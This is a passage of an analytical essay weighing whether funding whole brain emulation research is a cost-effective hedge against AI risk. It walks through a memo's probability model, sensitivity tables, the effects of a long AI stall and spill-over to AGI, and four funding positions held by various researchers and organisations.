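The author uses 0.3 months, or about nine days. Suppose the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing each month, an emulation takes T months to build, and the money saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is approximately:

V = hΔ × e^(−hT)

The second factor is the chance that the moratorium survives for T months, and hΔ is the chance that it collapses in the short period that the money saved. If it is nearly certain to collapse early, the emulation comes too late either way, and if it is nearly certain to last, the emulation comes in time either way. V is highest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts 12 months on average:

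V = Δ / (eT) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Since the timing is unlikely to be so convenient, the author prefers 0.3%. This choice matters less than one might expect. V is about 0.2% if the moratorium lasts three months on average, 0.4% if it lasts five years and 0.2% if it lasts ten.

The author then estimates how likely it is that any of this will matter. There is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, given that, a 10% chance that world politics permits a moratorium, which makes 1% overall. In that world, having emulations in time lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the three numbers gives the value of the $100 million:

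1% × 0.3% × 10% = 0.0003%, or 3 in a million

For eight billion people, reducing the risk by 3 in a million is equivalent to saving about 24,000 lives, at around $4,000 each. The memo's conclusion that the investment is probably not cost-effective therefore depends on there being cheaper ways to reduce the same risk.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | Reduction in existential risk from $100 million |
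|---|---|
| The memo's figures | 3 in a million |
| The moratorium collapses at the most favourable rate | 9 in a million |
| The money saves 3 months instead of 0.3 | 30 in a million |
| Both 10% guesses become 50% | 75 in a million |
| Having emulations in time lowers the risk by 1 point instead of 10 | 0.3 in a million |

The answer depends most on the two 10% guesses, for which the memo gives little evidence, and least on the moratorium formula, which is the most careful part of the model. Someone who trusts emulated people more than the author does, and thinks governments are more likely to agree on a moratorium, could reasonably arrive at a value 25 times higher.

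The memo also suggests that smaller grants save more time per dollar. It estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months, half as much as $100 million, which would make each dollar five times as effective. But if the field's time savings were divided in proportion to spending, as in the first table, $10 million would save only about 0.04 months, and each dollar would be only slightly more effective than in the larger grant.

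### How a long technical stall changes the answer

The model assumes that capable AI exists and that only politics is holding it back. If AI progress instead stalled for a long time for technical reasons, people would have to develop emulation without capable AI's help, and the danger would be that somebody developed AGI first. The same formula applies if h is the yearly chance that AGI arrives and T is the number of years until emulation.

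Sandberg's median date of 2064 is 38 years away. To have the same effect of at most 0.9%, $100 million would have to bring emulation forward by about one year. This is plausible, since the field spends around $30 million a year and there would be no powerful AI to make the work obsolete. A long stall in AI progress therefore mainly raises the chance that emulation matters, and doesn't greatly change the chance that the money changes the outcome.

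Suppose there is a 15% chance of a long stall, and a 50% chance that emulations would be useful in one because no AGI would outclass them. The memo's 1% then becomes 7.5%, and the value of $100 million rises from 3 to about 22 in a million. If everyone knew that a long stall had begun, the value would be 150 in a million. These figures still assume that emulation research does nothing to end the stall.

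The chance that AGI has not arrived when emulation is ready is e^(−hT), where h is the yearly chance of AGI and T is the wait for emulation in years. With spill-over, emulation research raises h as well as shortening T, so it makes emulation more likely to come first only if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it raises the yearly chance of AGI. If a programme halved the wait from 32 years to 16 but doubled the yearly chance of AGI from 4% to 8%, the chance that emulation came first would fall slightly, from about 27% to 26%.

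On the memo's estimates, emulation research passes this test easily. An extra $100 million would bring emulation forward by a year and AGI by about a day, or four days on the high estimate. The result would be close if brain research supplied nearly all the remaining progress towards AGI and money for emulation was also about ten times as useful for that progress as other spending on relevant neuroscience. Both conditions could hold if AGI had stalled for lack of an idea about how to learn and the money funded research on how neurons learn. They would be much less likely to hold if the money went to microscopes. If $100 million brought emulation forward by only a month, emulation research could fail the test on the first condition alone.

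### Four positions and the beliefs behind them

| Position | What it assumes about AGI's timing | What it assumes about spill-over |
|---|---|---|
| Fund emulation as a hedge | A stall of decades is reasonably likely | Emulation gains more than brain-inspired AI does |
| Fund only connectomics | AGI is far enough away for researchers to finish the maps and use them | Maps reveal little about how the cortex learns |
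| Study governance without speeding emulation up | Emulation will matter at some point, before AGI or after it | Too uncertain to act on |
| Refrain from emulation research | AGI is far enough away for brain research to bring it forward | Large, and it comes before any emulation |

Koene's argument for funding emulation as a hedge depends on a long stall in AGI progress, because the memo's author expects money spent now to have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. Supporters of this position don't all want to fund the same thing. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI Neurotech BCI and WBE for AI Alignment* includes "low-fidelity" approaches alongside faithful digital copies of the brain. Low-fidelity models would be cheaper and quicker to build, but they are also the partial emulations AI developers could most easily use.

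One could also wait to see whether AGI stalls before paying for a hedge. Waiting avoids most of the spill-over and loses little if AGI arrives in the early 2030s. But fewer than 500 people work on emulation, and the memo predicts that hiring, training and building laboratories will take years. A small programme to train people and improve microscopes would make it possible to expand quickly later, and would involve little research on learning.

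Funding only connectomics, which Byrnes favours, comes close to this. It has the best chance of passing the spill-over test if he is right that maps would reveal much about human drives and little about the cortex's learning algorithm. But estimates for a complete mouse connectome range from 5 to 15 years, so the maps might come too late if AGI arrives in 2032. The memo's author adds that a finished map would help a later emulation only if it happened to record the right molecules, which nobody can check until the update rules are known.

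80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that research on governing emulation could be important, but unsure whether speeding emulation up would be good. Its profile's reasons for speeding it up are that people have long experience of understanding human minds and that emulations of simpler animals, such as the roundworm, would give society some warning. The reasons against are the second transition, the help it might give to less safe kinds of AI, and the danger of bringing any transformative AI forward. 80,000 Hours considers work on emulation potentially very valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other kinds of AI and thinks the work would make emulation substantially more likely to come first. It knew of nobody working full-time on whether the work would have that effect.

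The value of governance research depends least on the order in which emulation and AGI arrive. Whether emulation arrived during a stall in AI progress or a year after AGI, lawmakers would have to decide who may be copied, whether a copy owns itself, how many copies one government may run, and what researchers may do to an emulated animal. Research on these questions also gives AI developers no information about how brains learn.

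People can oppose funding emulation research for quite different reasons. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research would be powerful enough to speed up AGI dangerously. The memo argues that it would have almost no effect on AGI and would arrive too late to help. Evidence that AGI was decades away would weaken the memo's case but strengthen the essay's, because brain research would have more time to produce something that AI developers could use.

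Bradley and Saad's case for delay depends on neither belief, since a long stall would not make mistreating an emulated person more acceptable. The Scientific American piece suggests there is also a case for holding back neuroscience and imaging until the risks of uploading are clearer, but it acknowledges that both fields have many other uses, including medicine and landmine detection, whose benefits probably outweigh the risks in the near term. A general slowdown would therefore give up large benefits, whereas a limit on experiments that run human emulations would have almost no effect on medicine today.
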